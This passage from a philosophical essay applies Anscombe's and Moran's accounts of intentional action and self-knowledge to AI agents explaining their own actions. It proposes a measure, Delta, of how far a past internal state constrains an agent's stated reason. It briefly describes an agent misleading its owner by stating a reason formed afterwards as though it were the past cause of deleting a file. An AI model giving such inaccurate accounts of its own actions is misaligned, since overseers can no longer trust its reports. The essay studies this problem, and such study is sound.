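Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "why?" applies to it, one that asks what the person was aiming at. For example, a man working a pump to fill a house's water tank can tell you why he is pumping. The handle also happens to click out a rhythm. If you ask why he is clicking out that rhythm, he may say that he noticed it only when he heard it, and then the question doesn't apply. He doesn't have to watch himself to know that he is pumping, because he knows it through his reasons for doing it.

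Moran distinguishes reasons that explain an action from reasons that justify it. Someone else can explain why you bet on a horse by saying you believed it would win, and the explanation is equally good if the belief was false. From your own point of view, the horse's chance of winning counts in favour of the bet, not your belief about it. So when someone asks whether you think it will win, you normally consider the horse, not your own psychology. In answering, you make up your mind and take responsibility for the result. This gives you an authority that no observer has, but it doesn't come from having a better view of your own mind.

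This reply works best for present attitudes. Moran accepts that when people talk about what they used to believe, their position can be much like an outsider's. Someone who says "I deleted it because it was out of date" is making a claim about what moved them at the time, and standing by the reason today can't make that claim true. A manager who hires a friend may sincerely cite the friend's excellent qualifications and be ready to defend them, but may still have hired the friend because of the friendship.

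Whether a language model can take responsibility for a reason in Moran's sense is an open question, but part of the idea can be tested without settling it. If the agent says that it deleted notes_old.txt because it was an outdated copy, the owner can ask whether it would also delete budget_old.xlsx, or point out that an old copy is sometimes the only correct one. An agent that takes responsibility for its reason should either apply it to the new file or withdraw it and act differently afterwards. The stated reason can influence what the agent does later in the same conversation because it stays in the context, but any commitment carries over to a new conversation only if someone saves it or the agent would have acted that way anyway.

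The reply is perhaps most useful when the agent never settled on a reason. If it deletes notes_old.txt in only 60 of 100 reruns, it may have no past reason to report, but it can still consider whether deleting the file was a good idea. The honest answer would then be "I can't say what led to it, but an outdated copy is safe to delete" or "I can't say what led to it, and I shouldn't have done it". The owner could rely on or dispute either answer. But the agent can mislead the owner by putting a present judgement in the past tense, because "I deleted it because it was outdated" doesn't show whether the agent had that reason when it deleted the file or formed it when asked.

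### Reconstruction by degrees

Even if these objections are right, every explanation after the fact is probably a reconstruction to some extent. But explanations differ in how much the past event constrains them. One way to measure this is to ask how much an explanation would change if the past state had been different but everything an outsider could see had stayed the same.

Suppose researchers keep the visible text $T$ fixed and give the agent stored states $S$ from one of two earlier runs. In one run, a readme file prompted the deletion. In the other, something else did. The difference in how often the agent names the readme is

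$$\Delta = P(\text{names readme} \mid T, S_{\text{readme}}) - P(\text{names readme} \mid T, S_{\text{other}})$$

If the agent names the readme 70% of the time in both cases, $\Delta$ is 0 and the difference between the two runs doesn't affect its account, however plausible it sounds. If the rates are 70% and 50%, $\Delta$ is 0.2, so the past has some influence on the answer, but general knowledge could explain much of it. In the transplant experiments, where the models chose between two labels, the corresponding figure was close to 1.

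The researchers should replace the earlier states, not just remove them. An agent that normally reads its motive from the stored states might infer it from the file names when the states are missing, and give the same explanation. The states would then seem never to have mattered, even though Martin and Deutscher would say they were a cause of the explanation the agent gave when it had them.

A high $\Delta$ would show that the agent was using something a reader of the text does not have. It would not show that the reader does worse in ordinary conversations, where the text usually gives good clues to the cause. The measure applies to one claim at a time, and claims in the same account can have very different values. If someone could have run the same test on the woman who read *The War of the Ghosts*, the two names would probably have scored near 1, and much of the rest of her story might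 have scored near 0.
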